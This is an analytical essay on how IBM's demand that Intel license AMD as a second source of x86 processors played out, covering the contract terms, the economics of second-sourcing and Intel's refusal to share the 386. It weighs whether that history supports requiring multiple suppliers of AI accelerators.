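# Second-sourcing in the x86 and IBM PC era as a precedent for requiring multiple suppliers of AI chips

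## What a second source is, and the argument from the x86 precedent

Second-sourcing means arranging for more than one firm to supply the same electronic part. The best-known case is the IBM PC, which IBM launched in August 1981 with a processor designed by Intel. IBM's purchasing department insisted that Intel find another American firm able to make and ship the chip. In February 1982, Intel signed an agreement with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a smaller company that had started out making other firms' designs.

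Companies that build AI systems now depend on their suppliers at least as heavily. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, Nvidia has more than 80 per cent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC said in 2024 that its technology went into 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators. The dangers of relying on so few firms might shrink if a government, or a group of large buyers, required or paid for a second supplier, much as IBM required Intel to have one. The PC case seems to support this idea, but how strongly depends on what a second supplier was in the 1980s and what it did for the firms that bought from it.

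### Processors, accelerators and the firms that make them

A processor is the chip that carries out a program's instructions. Each processor can carry out only a fixed set of instructions, called its instruction set, and a program written for one instruction set will not run directly on a chip with another. Intel's x86 instruction set is named after the 8086, released in 1978, and its successors whose numbers also ended in 86. The IBM PC used the 8088, a variant of the 8086 that was cheaper to use. People who owned PC software needed an x86 chip to run it.

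An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing video games and do many calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does them in order. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an accelerator designed for AI from the start. Accelerators from different makers have no common instruction set, and much of today's AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform.

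In the 1980s Intel designed and manufactured its own chips, so when AMD began to make the 8086, buyers gained a second company and a second factory. Nvidia designs its chips but pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. Buyers who can choose between two accelerator designers that both use TSMC still depend on one manufacturer.

### Three kinds of second supplier

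A second source, in the broad sense, is another firm that can supply a buyer with the same part or one that does the same job. This definition covers three arrangements that require very different things of the buyer.

A *licensed second source* makes the original designer's chip with the designer's permission and technical help. AMD was one for Intel's 8086. Tom Dunlap, once Intel's general counsel, described the deal in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision* (2008), a group interview with four former Intel executives: "AMD wrote us a check, we transferred the product." For the 8085, an earlier chip, Intel had even given AMD its masks, the stencils used to print a circuit onto silicon, because customers wanted to know that the two firms' parts were the same. A computer maker could put either firm's chip in the same socket without changing anything else.

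Some firms, though, made identical parts without Intel's approval or help. Dunlap counts about a dozen makers of the 8085, some of which were able to make it without Intel's help because they already held licences to its patents. *The Microcomputer* (Kleiman, 1975), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, noted that Texas Instruments and AMD had decided to second-source some Intel products without formal approval. If their copies worked, such firms served buyers as well as licensed sources did, but to Intel they were competitors it had not chosen. The definition of a second source depends on permission and help because the original designer can later withhold both.

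A *compatible rival* sells its own design, which runs the same software as the original. Cyrix, a Texas company that produced chips of the 386 and 486 generations without Intel's help, was one. Rivals' chips can be compatible to different degrees. Jack Carsten, who had run Intel's components business, said in the same interview that none of the clones was completely compatible and that small discrepancies helped Intel keep most of the business. That is a competitor's opinion, and Carsten left Intel in 1987, before the 486 existed. His colleague Dave House distinguished chips that fit the same socket from chips that only run the same programs. If a chip doesn't fit the same socket, the computer maker has to design a new circuit board, but the customer who buys the finished computer may notice no difference.

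AMD moved from licensed second source to independent supplier. After Intel declined to hand over the 386, AMD studied the chip and released its own version in March 1991. A dissenting judge in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp.* (Supreme Court of California, 1994) wrote that a license would have limited how hard AMD could compete, because AMD would have paid Intel royalties and sold an identical product. With its own 386, the judge noted, AMD owed no royalties and could advertise a chip it considered faster than Intel's.

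An *independent alternative* does the same work but needs its own software or system design. Google's TPU trains and runs AI models, as an Nvidia GPU does, but a program tuned for CUDA must be adapted to run on it. The TPU may not meet even the broad definition of a second source for every buyer. The OECD observes that the big technology companies have typically offered their in-house accelerators only through their own cloud services, so customers rent the chips rather than own them. The TPU counts as a second source for a company that is willing to rent and can pay for the software work, but it may not for one that wants to fill its own data centre. AMD's accelerators are also independent alternatives, since they need their own software. AMD once made Intel's design under licence and later competed with chips that ran Intel's software, but it sells neither kind of substitute for an Nvidia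 GPU.

### From the Pentagon to the purchasing department

Licensed second-sourcing grew out of military buying. If the armed forces designed a missile around one integrated circuit, a bad production run or the supplier's exit could delay the whole missile. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, explains that the military therefore required its suppliers to develop a second domestic producer of an "electronically and functionally identical product". To comply, firms exchanged designs and shared enough manufacturing know-how for the copies to match.

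The military could insist on this because for a time it was most of the market. In the figures that Mowery reproduces, government took every integrated circuit sold in the United States in 1962, 55 per cent of them in 1965 and 10 per cent in 1978. Patents did not stand in the way either. Carsten, who entered the industry in 1965, recalled that a firm making parts under a military contract needed no licence. (American law lets the patent holder claim compensation from the government but not stop the work.)

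Computer makers' share of purchases of those circuits rose from zero in 1962 to 37.5 per cent in 1978, and they kept the military's purchasing habits. Carsten recalled in 2008 that purchasing departments at companies such as IBM and Honeywell required several sources for a part before it could be designed into a machine. Kleiman, who interviewed managers at all the major microprocessor firms, reported in 1975 that large computer companies committed to long production runs had begun to set the same condition. They feared that a vendor "cannot or chooses not to supply" a component later. One of them, NCR, planned to be its own second source for Intel parts. Kleiman's study supports Carsten's recollection, which is weaker evidence because it came some thirty years later.

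Sellers had their own reasons to accept second-sourcing. A customer who trusts the supply is more willing to design the chip into a product, and Kleiman lists a larger total market among the innovator's gains. But sellers needed only the appearance of a second supplier to get these benefits. Carsten said they wanted "as many paper sources as you could find but no real sources". By his account, they would persuade another firm to publish a data sheet and announce that it planned to make the chip, then ensure that it never shipped any.

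Intel's first attempts to second-source the 8086 signed up three companies but left it without a working second source, whether or not anyone intended that. Carsten persuaded Mostek, a Texas chipmaker run by an old friend, to sign up in about 1979, and Siemens in Germany and Fujitsu in Japan also agreed. In late 1980 Mostek dropped the 8086 for the 68000, Motorola's competing processor, and its chief executive complained that Intel had never given it any real help. According to Carsten, Siemens and Fujitsu did get help but still could not build the chip. This is why IBM, as Carsten remembered it, demanded a domestic source that could actually ship the product. A modern rule that only counted suppliers would be easy to satisfy by signing companies that agree to make a chip but never deliver it.

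### Four risks under one name

"Concentration risk" is the harm that could result from many users depending on one or a few suppliers. This one term covers at least four different harms.

The most familiar problem with a sole source, the only firm from which a buyer can get a part, is that it can charge more than a firm with competitors. The OECD puts Nvidia's gross margin above 70 per cent, meaning that more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales is left after the direct cost of the goods. A margin that high could reflect market power, but a firm with a much better product might also earn it. A licensed second source may lower prices less than hoped, because it pays royalties to the firm it is meant to compete with.

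Ted Jenkins, another of the former Intel executives, said that military buyers worried more about interrupted supply than about price. He mentioned an episode of microscopic cracks in military chips from Fairchild, an early semiconductor company, and swings in demand that occasionally caused shortages. Protecting against such interruptions requires a second factory, because a second designer that uses the same foundry gives little protection if a fire, an earthquake or a blockade stops production there.

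Technology may also improve more slowly because one firm sets the pace. Mowery credits the military's second-source rule with increasing the number and variety of technical approaches that American firms tried. The rule called for identical parts, so this effect was indirect. Firms that had to share designs and process knowledge trained their future competitors. Mowery gives joint credit to a 1956 antitrust settlement under which AT&T licensed its basic transistor patents to anyone at nominal rates, so the history does not show how much the rule did alone.

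The remaining risk is power over who gets chips. Kleiman's phrase about a vendor that "cannot or chooses not to" supply covers this risk, because a supplier that can refuse an order can also choose among its customers. A government can also control who gets chips. According to Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals* (2026), the Trump administration was weighing rules in March 2026 that would make foreign buyers obtain a US government licence for American AI chips. A second American supplier would not weaken that control. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a law firm's guide to a January 2026 rule, says the rule changed the licence review for chips below set limits on computing performance and memory bandwidth. The rule's examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, so a foreign buyer who switched from one to the other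 would still deal with the same licensing office.

### The argument in four premises

The case for copying IBM's policy can be set out as follows.

1. Second suppliers reduced computer makers' dependence on Intel.
2. Identifiable conditions made this possible: a buyer with leverage, the legal right to make the chips, compatibility with existing machines and software, and factory capacity.
3. Those conditions exist for AI accelerators, or governments and large buyers could create them.
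4. The risks that second suppliers would thereby reduce are the ones that matter.

If all four are true, there is good reason to expect that requiring or subsidising second suppliers of accelerators would make dependence on a few firms less dangerous. But each is harder to establish than it looks.

The term "second suppliers" in Premise 1 covers two different kinds of supplier. AMD made the 8086 under a license from Intel, but it made its own 386 without Intel's agreement. If prices fell when AMD's 386 arrived in 1991, that would be evidence that compatible rivals lower prices, but hardly any evidence that licensing does. "Dependence" is also ambiguous, because a computer maker might have escaped high prices and still been exposed to shortages.

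The Siemens and Fujitsu episode lends some support to premise 2, because an agreement and technical help were not enough without a factory that could make the part. Accounts of IBM's leverage differ. Carsten remembered IBM holding back production of the PC until Intel found a second source, with a competing design around the 68000 ready to replace it. An article in EEJournal, a trade publication, also says IBM was looking for a processor with a second source when it made its choice. House remembered the pressure starting only after the PC was on sale and succeeding. The dates fit House's version somewhat better, because Intel gives 12 August 1981 for the launch and the agreement with AMD came six months later, though IBM could have asked early and waited. In Carsten's version IBM could threaten to go elsewhere, whereas in House's it had already built a successful product around Intel's chip,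 so its leverage must have come mostly from the size of its orders. Today's large buyers of accelerators seem closer to IBM in House's version, because they already have software written for Nvidia's chips.

Premise 3 allows for conditions that somebody would have to create, some more easily than others. A factory can be built with enough money and years, and a legislature can change when a patent holder may refuse a license. Compatibility took no extra work for IBM because AMD was making Intel's own design, but a buyer who switches from Nvidia to an independent alternative needs programmers to spend time making its software work on the new chips.

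Premise 4 is partly a value judgement. A start-up short of money may care most about prices, while a government in Europe or Asia may care most about whether the US government can cut off its supply of chips. The US government may see that power as a safeguard it wants to keep. All of them could accept the first three premises and still want different second suppliers, or none.

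## Why Intel licensed AMD, and on what terms

When Mostek dropped the 8086, Intel lost its only American second source and Motorola gained one. If IBM really had a 68000 design in reserve, as Carsten remembered, it could choose between Motorola's processor, which had two American makers, and Intel's, which had one. Siemens and Fujitsu had failed to build the 8086. They had a reason to try, because Intel had given them the right to ship the chip to their own computer divisions, as Carsten recalled in the Computer History Museum's interview.

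Intel's executives soon settled on AMD as the replacement. AMD had made Intel's earlier 8080 and 8085, and Carsten remembered that it had a good reputation as a second source. But AMD had since switched to Zilog, another processor company, and was manufacturing and advertising Zilog's chips. Intel sent Robert Noyce, one of its founders, to sound out AMD's chief executive, Jerry Sanders, an old friend. Noyce came back and warned that the deal would not be cheap.

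According to the Supreme Court of California's 1994 judgment, which takes its facts from the arbitrator in the two firms' later dispute, Intel hoped to make the 8086's basic design the market standard because that would help it sell the chip's successors. AMD felt that an earlier second-source agreement with Intel had gone badly, and it would have to give up Zilog to sign a new one. It wanted a long contract that would cover both the 8086 and its successors, which did not exist yet.

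### What IBM could threaten, and when

Carsten remembered IBM's pressure coming before the PC's launch, but House thought it came only afterwards. House based his view on how IBM had organised the project. Nick Donofrio, once the technical assistant to IBM's chief executive, had told him that the chief executive instructed the PC team in Boca Raton, Florida, to work outside the normal organisation. The purchasing department therefore had no part in the design. Ted Jenkins, who negotiated with the Boca Raton team for Intel, also remembered the team as proud of its independence.

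The signing date of February 1982 leaves enough time for House's sequence of events. But Abort Retry Fail, a newsletter on computing history, says the firms announced the deal in October 1981, only about two months after the launch. For House's sequence to hold, Intel would have had to come under pressure, pick a partner, win AMD back from Zilog and agree at least the outline of an unusually complicated contract in that time. If the October date is right, either IBM was pressing Intel before the launch, as Carsten said, or Intel started looking for a partner on its own. Microprocessor Report, a trade newsletter, also says that IBM told Intel to license the 8088 to other manufacturers, but this is compatible with both House's and Carsten's recollections.

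House gave another reason to think second sources mattered from the start, in this case for the chips that supported the processor. A PC needed half a dozen or so of these chips, called peripherals, for jobs such as input and output. The 8088 could use Intel's older peripherals, which were cheap and already came from several makers, while Motorola's peripherals for the 68000 were running late. House believed this was a large part of why IBM chose the 8088. Earlier second-sourcing had helped make the peripherals cheap, so IBM's team benefited from it even while ignoring the purchasing department's rules.

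IBM also had leverage over Intel that did not depend on the PC. By Carsten's account, IBM had been buying Intel's memory systems since about 1978, and in one year it bought more than $40 million worth, when Intel's total sales were a couple of hundred million. Nobody in the interview described IBM threatening to cut those orders, but a supplier that gets something like a fifth of its revenue from one customer has reason to be obliging without a threat. Even if House was right that the PC's design was already fixed, IBM could still hurt Intel by buying less of its other products.

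A story Jenkins told suggests that IBM worried about supply at least as much as price. As PC production grew, IBM's orders for some peripherals rose within a quarter from almost nothing to 100,000 a month. Two IBM employees told Jenkins privately that Intel was running about a week and a half late and needed to deliver ten times as many chips within five weeks, which they did not trust it to do. They tracked Intel's deliveries by the week, while Intel looked only at monthly totals. Jenkins admitted that in their place he might be sceptical too. Intel found more capacity, and two months later IBM told him it had stopped worrying. A second source would have helped with this kind of problem even if it did little for prices.

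### The agreements of 1976 and 1982

A 1976 agreement had already licensed certain Intel patents and copyrights to AMD. Patent cross-licences, in which two firms let each other use their patents, were common in the industry. Dunlap explained that in the early 1980s a single chip might need 100 or even 1,000 patents, held by several companies, and that it made more sense for companies to trade licences than to sue one another. Such a licence removes a legal obstacle, but the licensee still has to work out how to make the chip.

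The copyright licence became important because the 8086 and its successors contained microcode, small programs inside the processor that carry out its more complex instructions. The agreement did not make clear what AMD could do with the microcode. Slater (1992) reported in *AMD Awarded 386 Rights, $15 Million Damages* that the firms were still in court ten years after the 1982 deal over whether AMD's right to copy Intel's microcode included the right to sell chips that contained it, which Intel denied.

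The 1982 agreement extended the 1976 licences to 1995 and added the practical help they lacked. It was also meant to last. Bill Davidow, an Intel executive, had suggested replacing one-off deals with a standing system for getting second sources. The contract ran for ten years, but after five either side could cancel it on a year's notice, so each firm could count on the other for only about six years. That is a short time when a new processor takes several years to design and customers may use it for several more.

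During that time, either firm could choose to become a second source for products the other offered it. According to FindLaw's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corporation*, the text of an appeal ruling that the state supreme court later reversed, the firm receiving a product got the necessary licences and a "manufacturing package" of technical and other data on how to make the part. In return it paid royalties on each sale, which the appeal court put at three per cent.

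Judges disagreed about whether a licensee also got a have-made right, meaning the right to pay another company to manufacture the chip. The appeal court said the contract had specifically withheld it, and a dissenting judge in the supreme court wrote that neither firm could subcontract the manufacturing. But the supreme court majority said in a footnote that the contract had not expressly excluded have-made rights and that, without a finding by the arbitrator, it could not rule them out. In 1982 this made little difference, since AMD had its own factories. If the right was missing, that may have suited IBM, because a licensee that must make the chip itself gives buyers a second factory as well as a second seller. A licence without have-made rights would be useless to a company like Nvidia, which has no factory.

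AMD paid cash for the 8086 and certain other listed products, and owed Intel some royalties. It had to earn later chips by exchange. When one firm accepted a product the other had developed, the developer earned credit towards the accepting firm's products. A formula set each chip's value from its complexity and size. After 1985, AMD would have open access to Intel's products if Intel had accepted AMD designs of sufficient value. The arbitrator later found that Intel had no duty to accept the particular designs that would have earned AMD the 386.

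AMD and Intel understood their agreement differently. AMD thought it was something like a partnership, in which the firms would agree in advance who would develop what and so avoid paying twice for the same research. Intel thought it was a series of separate bargains, with no duty continuing from one to the next. The arbitrator rejected both readings. In his view, neither firm had to act substantially against its own interest, but each had to negotiate in good faith to make the relationship work, and should cancel the agreement if it could not do that.

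AMD tried to secure rights to Intel's next generation by naming a specific chip, and may have picked the wrong one. Dunlap recalled that the agreement gave AMD special rights to the 432, a separate processor Intel was developing. In 1982 Intel's engineers believed they could not extend the 8086 to handle 32 bits of data at a time, so they expected the 432 to be the company's 32-bit product. The 432 failed, and the 386, which ran the 8086's software, succeeded instead. A buyer or government that wants a second source for future products runs the same risk if it lists them by name.

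According to Slater, another clause barred an arbitrator from awarding lost profits or consequential damages, the losses that follow indirectly from a breach. This weakened the contract, because lost profits are most of what a second source stands to lose. A firm that withheld a valuable chip would not have had to pay for the sales its partner missed. The arbitrator eventually ruled the limit void, but neither firm could have known that in 1982.

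### Paying in chips

The exchange was supposed to solve a staffing problem at Intel. Carsten said Intel could not get good designers to work on peripherals, because the work was difficult and brought little prestige, and everybody wanted to design processors. Under the agreement, AMD would develop mostly peripherals and Intel the processors, so each could sell a fuller range. Dunlap insisted that this, more than royalties, was the long-term goal.

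The firms needed a way to compare a disk controller with a microprocessor. Their formula was meant to measure design effort. It corrected for how finely each firm could print its circuits, so that a company with a more advanced factory would gain no advantage, and it gave somewhat less weight to memory, which takes up a lot of space but needs little design work. Jenkins still thought it a clever idea in 2008, but pointed out that it left out market size, so a chip that nobody wanted could be worth as much as one that sold very well.

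The formula also gave AMD more credit for a large, complicated disk controller, for example, than for a small, simple one that did the job equally well. Intel would prefer the small one, because more of them fit on each silicon wafer and each costs less to make. Carsten said that AMD had every reason to produce as big and complicated a chip as it could, and Jenkins remembered one that was more than half memory. The agreement had no procedure for Intel to approve a design's specifications before AMD did the work. Intel could only comment, and House said that it often did.

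All of these men had worked for Intel, and the fault was not AMD's alone. In an internal memo that Slater quotes, someone at Intel complained that the company had asked AMD to design something, told it the result was too slow, and then said it knew a better way but would not explain it. Still, according to FindLaw's text, the arbitrator agreed with Intel that AMD's products were inferior and held that Intel had sound business reasons for turning them down.

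By 1984, Dunlap recalled, AMD had still produced nothing that Intel wanted in exchange. Intel needed a second source for two new processors, the 80186 and the 80286, so the firms amended the contract. Intel in effect lent AMD the credit it lacked, and AMD agreed to pay higher royalties until it had repaid that credit with its own designs. Intel also agreed to accept several products that AMD was still developing, some on condition that the two firms settled the final specifications. The arbitrator found that if Intel had taken even some of these products, AMD would have had unrestricted access to Intel's product line and owed no royalties.

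The amendment gave AMD the two chips at once, but it also gave Intel a new reason to refuse AMD's designs, because each one it accepted would bring the end of the royalties closer. Slater reports that AMD paid $23 million in disputed royalties into a reserve account, and that the arbitrator later let Intel keep the money. Although AMD was a real second source, Intel products, including the processors transferred under the contract, made up only about ten per cent of its sales in 1985.

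### IBM's own licence

As well as relying on AMD, IBM negotiated the right in 1983 to make essentially the whole family of Intel microprocessors itself, Dunlap said, on condition that it put them only in its own computers. In exchange, it promised to buy a certain share of its processors from Intel, but only if Intel could deliver them, House added.

This protected IBM well against a shortage, because if Intel's factories fell behind, IBM could make more of its own chips without breaking its promise. It protected IBM less well against high prices, because IBM had to keep buying its agreed share as long as Intel could deliver. Dunlap did not give the percentage or say how the contract set the price, so it is unclear how exposed IBM was to high prices. He was recalling the deal twenty-five years later, though he had been Intel's lawyer and House confirmed the main terms.

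Other computer makers got nothing directly from the arrangement, because IBM could not sell the chips to them. It may even have hurt them. IBM's demands had brought AMD in, but once IBM could supply itself, it had less reason to insist that Intel keep a second source on the open market. A large buyer's leverage helps smaller buyers only if they can also use what the large buyer wants.

### Why a seller might invite a competitor

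Intel wanted a second source to supply IBM because of pressure from IBM. Intel also expected a second source to attract other customers, and Dunlap said the aim was a smaller share of a much bigger market.

Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, worked out when this reasoning holds. In their model, a monopolist's customers must spend money to start using its product. Once they have, the monopolist can raise its price, and it cannot guarantee beforehand that it won't. Customers who foresee this may not buy. If the setup costs are large, the monopolist can increase its profits by arranging for a competitor to enter the market later, because customers can then expect competition to keep the price down.

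As a hypothetical example, suppose a computer maker must spend 60 to design a machine around a new Intel chip. The chips it then needs are worth 100 to it and cost 20 to make, so the project as a whole would yield a gain of 20. If Intel is the only seller, it charges 100, because a computer maker that has already spent the 60 will pay anything up to 100 rather than abandon its machine. The computer maker ends up 60 worse off. If it foresees this, it never starts the project, and Intel sells nothing.

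Now suppose Intel licenses AMD in advance for a royalty of 15. AMD then pays 20 to make the chips and 15 for the royalty, so it can sell them for as little as 35. Intel could go lower, since its cost is 20, but it has no reason to, because at a price of 35 it earns 15 whether it or AMD makes the sale. Competition therefore brings the price down to 35. The buyer pays 60 for the design and 35 for the chips, and gains 5. Intel earns 15, whereas without the license it would have earned nothing.

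More generally, if the chips are worth *v* to the buyer, the design costs *k*, production costs *c* and the royalty is *r*, then the price is *c* + *r* and the buyer gains *v* − *k* − *c* − *r*. It will go ahead only if the royalty is no more than *v* − *k* − *c*, which here is 20. The result changes a good deal with the royalty and with the timing:

| Situation | Price | Buyer's gain | Intel's gain |
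|---|---|---|---|
| Intel alone, buyer has not yet committed | no sale | 0 | 0 |
| Second source, royalty of 15 | 35 | 5 | 15 |
| Second source, royalty of 20 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Second source, royalty of 3 per cent of the price | 20.6 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| Intel alone, buyer has already spent the 60 | 100 | −60 | 80 |

The three per cent row uses the rate that the appeal court found in the real contract. If AMD had competed as hard as the example assumes, Intel's customers would have received nearly all the gain and Intel almost none. Intel presumably expected a different result. AMD might not have had the capacity or the wish to push prices down that far, and it was also supposed to give Intel designs of its own in return. Sales of later chips may have mattered most. Intel could accept low earnings on the 8086 if that made it the standard, because customers with software written for it would want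 the next chip in the family, which AMD had no certain right to make.

The example leaves out several other difficulties. AMD must be able to fill the whole order at the same cost as Intel. If it could make only a tenth of the chips, Intel could charge close to 100 for the rest. Splitting orders might also raise both firms' costs, if each firm's costs fall as it makes more chips. The two must compete rather than settle on a high price together. The buyer must also believe that the licence will last as long as its machine, which was not a safe assumption when either firm could cancel the contract after five years.

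Even if all this holds, Intel might have had a better way to reassure its customers. It could have signed a long contract that fixed the price, making AMD unnecessary, or compensated the buyer at the start. In the example, Intel could pay the full 60 for the design work, charge 100 later and keep 20, which is more than it earns with a second source at a royalty of 15.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe a model in which competition produces such compensation by itself. Two identical sellers compete for a buyer who will need the product twice. Each unit costs 20 to supply, and switching sellers costs the buyer 60. The seller who wins the first sale can charge 80 for the second, because its rival cannot go below 20 and the buyer would have to pay another 60 to switch. Knowing this, both sellers bid the price of the first sale down to minus 40. The buyer therefore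 pays 40 in total, which equals the cost of supplying both units.

Intel did face rivals for new designs in 1981, so some of this probably happened. But a price of minus 40 means paying a customer to take the chips, and the customer could keep the money and build very few machines. The problem is much smaller if the design costs 5 instead of 60, because a discount on the first order would cover that cost. This may help explain why Farrell and Gallini find that a monopolist with small setup costs can usually earn as much without committing to a price as by committing to one.

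Buyers also worried about more than price. Shepard's *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987) presents a related model in which sellers can contract on price but not on quality, so buyers don't believe a single supplier's promise of quality. Licensing a second supplier makes the two compete on quality, which can attract enough extra demand to make licensing worthwhile even if it raises the industry's costs. If prompt delivery counts as part of quality, this model fits IBM's complaints to Jenkins better than Farrell and Gallini's does.

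The theory of commitment also fits some of Intel's customers better than others. A second source can persuade a buyer only if the seller promises it before the buyer has committed itself. IBM was still uncommitted only if Carsten's account is right. In House's account, Intel gave in to a customer it could not risk annoying. Companies that had not yet chosen a processor were in the position that Farrell and Gallini describe, whichever account of IBM is right. Intel's managers clearly thought these companies cared about second sources. According to an internal note that Slater quotes, a public policy of sole-sourcing would limit the market for the 386.

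The incentive to license disappears once buyers are so committed that they will take the chip without a second source, as in the last row of the table. Buyers became more committed with each new x86 processor, since computer makers and their customers had more software that ran on nothing else. They were not yet that committed when Intel was selling the 80186 and 80286. Carsten said that neither was ever very popular and that Intel needed second sources "just to get them out there". Intel would not have needed second sources for a successor that customers were eager to buy, and the agreement did not oblige it to hand over such a chip.

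## How Intel ended the arrangement with the 386

Intel launched the 386 in October 1985 and never gave AMD the design. Intel was the only company selling the chip until AMD released its own version in March 1991. *How Intel Got Big* (Halfhill, 2009) puts Intel's share of the market at 30 per cent for the 8088, 65 per cent for the 286 and 100 per cent for the 386.

Those shares give a rough idea of what second sources had cost Intel. Suppose Intel earned the same on every chip it sold, and royalties were too small to matter. With 30 per cent of a market, it gained from second sources only if they made that market more than 3.3 times as large; with 65 per cent, the threshold was about 1.5 times. Competition also lowers prices, so the real thresholds were higher. A second source might have expanded the market enough for an unproven processor in 1982, but Intel had reason to doubt that the 386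 needed one.

### What had changed by 1985

House, who took over Intel's microprocessor business in 1983, told the Computer History Museum about a conversation with Andy Grove, Intel's president and later its chief executive, after IBM launched a 286-based PC in August 1984. Grove pointed out that the new machine had the same kind of case, memory, keyboard and display as the last one. Only the processor made it different, and Intel controlled that. Other companies were selling copies of the PC and needed x86 chips too, so Intel depended less on IBM.

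The 386 ran the software that PC owners already had, and it removed the x86 family's worst limitation. On earlier chips, programmers had to divide memory into blocks of at most 64 kilobytes, which House compared to crossing the United States in an aeroplane with a range of 500 miles. The 386 could treat up to four gigabytes of memory as one continuous block, which suited graphical programs such as Windows. According to Halfhill, the 386 cost more than $100 million to develop, twice as much as the 286.

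IBM was the customer with the most power to object, but it was busy designing an improved 286 in Manassas, Virginia, under its 1983 licence. It wanted to regain control of the PC from the firms copying it. The new chip was to run at 16 megahertz and use CMOS, a type of circuit that saves power. House told IBM several times that the 386 already did both and ran all the 286's programs. IBM turned him down, and by his account its purchasing department stopped worrying about the 386.

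Intel and Microsoft instead worked with Compaq, a leading maker of PC clones, which released a 386 machine in 1986, before IBM did. Carsten said IBM's own 286 failed. IBM and Intel also agreed to cancel IBM's licence and its promise to buy a share of its processors from Intel. Carsten recalled that IBM was angry with Intel in this period and sold its 20 per cent stake, but kept buying the processors it needed.

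Premise 2 of the argument from precedent requires a buyer with leverage. IBM still had plenty in 1985, but it did not use it to get a second source for the 386 because it did not expect to need the chip. A policy that relies on one large customer to keep a second supplier in business could fail if that customer made a similar misjudgement.

Intel's managers disagreed about whether to transfer the 386 to AMD. Carsten argued for the transfer and House argued against it. Grove sided with House after a fierce debate among senior executives. House remembered being sure from the start that the 386 would succeed. Carsten thought that if it had sold only as well as the 286, and a rival processor had become the standard, Intel's decision to be the sole supplier would have been a disaster.

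### Two factories instead of two companies

Customers still wanted protection against a failure at Intel. House answered that Intel would make the 386 in both a new factory and an existing one, and so would be its own "internal second source". Jenkins added that Intel was still using much of its capacity for memory chips and could switch some of it to processors if demand jumped.

This was a serious offer. Tech Monitor reported in mid-1987 that Intel was making the 386 in Livermore, California, and in Jerusalem, and planned to add plants in Oregon and Albuquerque. A fire in one plant would not have stopped the other. Intel was also getting better at copying a successful production process exactly from plant to plant, as House and a former colleague, John Novitsky, explained in a sidebar to Halfhill's article. A second Intel factory may have been a safer backup than a licensee's, since Siemens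 and Fujitsu had failed to make the 8086 even with help.

In 1987 Intel found that the 386 made errors in some 32-bit arithmetic. It had to change the masks, which slowed production just as demand tripled. Customers could get all the flawed chips they wanted for 16-bit work, but Intel rationed the corrected ones. Having two factories did not prevent the error, because both made the same circuit. As a licensed second source, AMD would also have been making Intel's design, so it could only have added capacity for the corrected version. A rival with its own design might have avoided the fault, but nobody was selling one yet.

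Rationing also let Intel choose which customers to supply. Some people in the industry told a newswire cited by Tech Monitor that IBM, Compaq and other big buyers were getting all the chips they wanted while smaller firms, especially in the Far East, got none. These claims were anonymous and came from people with an interest in the matter. Still, a firm that Intel turned away could not buy the chip from another supplier, however many factories Intel owned.

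Having two factories did not protect customers from high prices either. Some customers hoped that IBM, which they believed still had the right to make the 386, would do so and bring prices down. IBM could not have sold them its chips, but every chip it made for itself would have freed one of Intel's for another buyer.

Both factories also depended on Intel staying in business. Intel lost $173 million in 1986, and Richard Tedlow, the Harvard historian whose case study Halfhill was reviewing, estimated that it might have gone bankrupt within two years if the losses had continued.

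### What Intel let AMD and its customers believe

Most of what outsiders know about Intel's intentions comes from memos Intel had to produce in its dispute with AMD. J. Barton Phelps, the retired judge who arbitrated the case, concluded that from mid-1984 Intel wanted to be the only source of the 386. He found that Intel planned to stop accepting AMD's designs, so that AMD could not earn the 386 in exchange for them, and to keep this decision secret.

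An October 1984 memo, quoted by the Supreme Court of California, set out a plan for Intel's managers to assure AMD that it was still their main partner and to "take no more AMD products under the current agreement". In notes of a conversation with Grove, quoted by Slater, House wrote that Intel did not need a second source for the 386, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one", and that the current talks were "only aimed at keeping AMD tied up with us". One reason to keep talking, according to a 1986 memo, was that Intel did not want AMD to go to the Japanese chipmakers Hitachi or NEC.

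Intel applied the same strategy to customers, planning to keep up a "business as usual posture in the marketplace" to protect the 386's market. AMD unknowingly became one of Carsten's "paper sources", and Intel could reassure buyers about later prices, as in Farrell and Gallini's model, as long as they believed that AMD would make the chip.

How many customers Intel misled, and for how long, is less clear. If Intel pretended that AMD would make the chip and also offered its own two factories as a substitute for AMD, it probably told different customers different things or changed its story over time. By mid-1987 an Intel official, Gene Meieran, was openly defending single-sourcing.

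Intel may also have been less decided than Phelps thought. In September 1985 an executive proposed identifying valuable products for AMD to develop. This would prolong the talks, but also give Intel something useful in return if it decided it needed AMD after all. In another internal memo, Intel admitted that AMD had correctly seen the proposal as "a non-proposal". Dunlap recalled that AMD rejected an offer in about 1985, before the 386 succeeded, and thought that accepting it could have changed everything. If he meant the same offer, AMD's refusal looks more sensible in light of Intel's memo than it does in his account.

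Grove defended Intel in a press release after the 1992 award. He said Intel had tried during 1985 and 1986 to make the agreement work, and that the memos came from frustration at AMD's failure to deliver products. The memo about taking no more AMD products weakens his account, because it was written in October 1984, before the efforts he described. But his complaint about the products had some basis. When House asked Jenkins's group whether it would use AMD's designs if it got them for free, the group said it wouldn't even put them into production. AMD replied that Intel was rejecting good products because Intel's own engineers had not designed them.

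### From the petition to the award

AMD petitioned for arbitration on 10 April 1987, and Intel gave notice later that month that it was ending the agreement. According to Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps* (2007), a lawyer first asked Phelps whether he had time for a five-to-six-week case. The case took four and a half years, with 355 days of hearings.

Phelps ruled on liability in October 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Advanced Micro Wins a Round in Fight With Intel* quotes the ruling, in which he accused Intel of "preaching good faith but practicing duplicity". One example he gave was a graphics chip called the Quad Pixel Display Manager. Intel had promised in 1984 to accept it if the two firms could agree on its specifications, then rejected it without trying to settle the differences. Phelps found that this broke Intel's duty to negotiate honestly, though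 Intel had no duty to accept the chip in the end.

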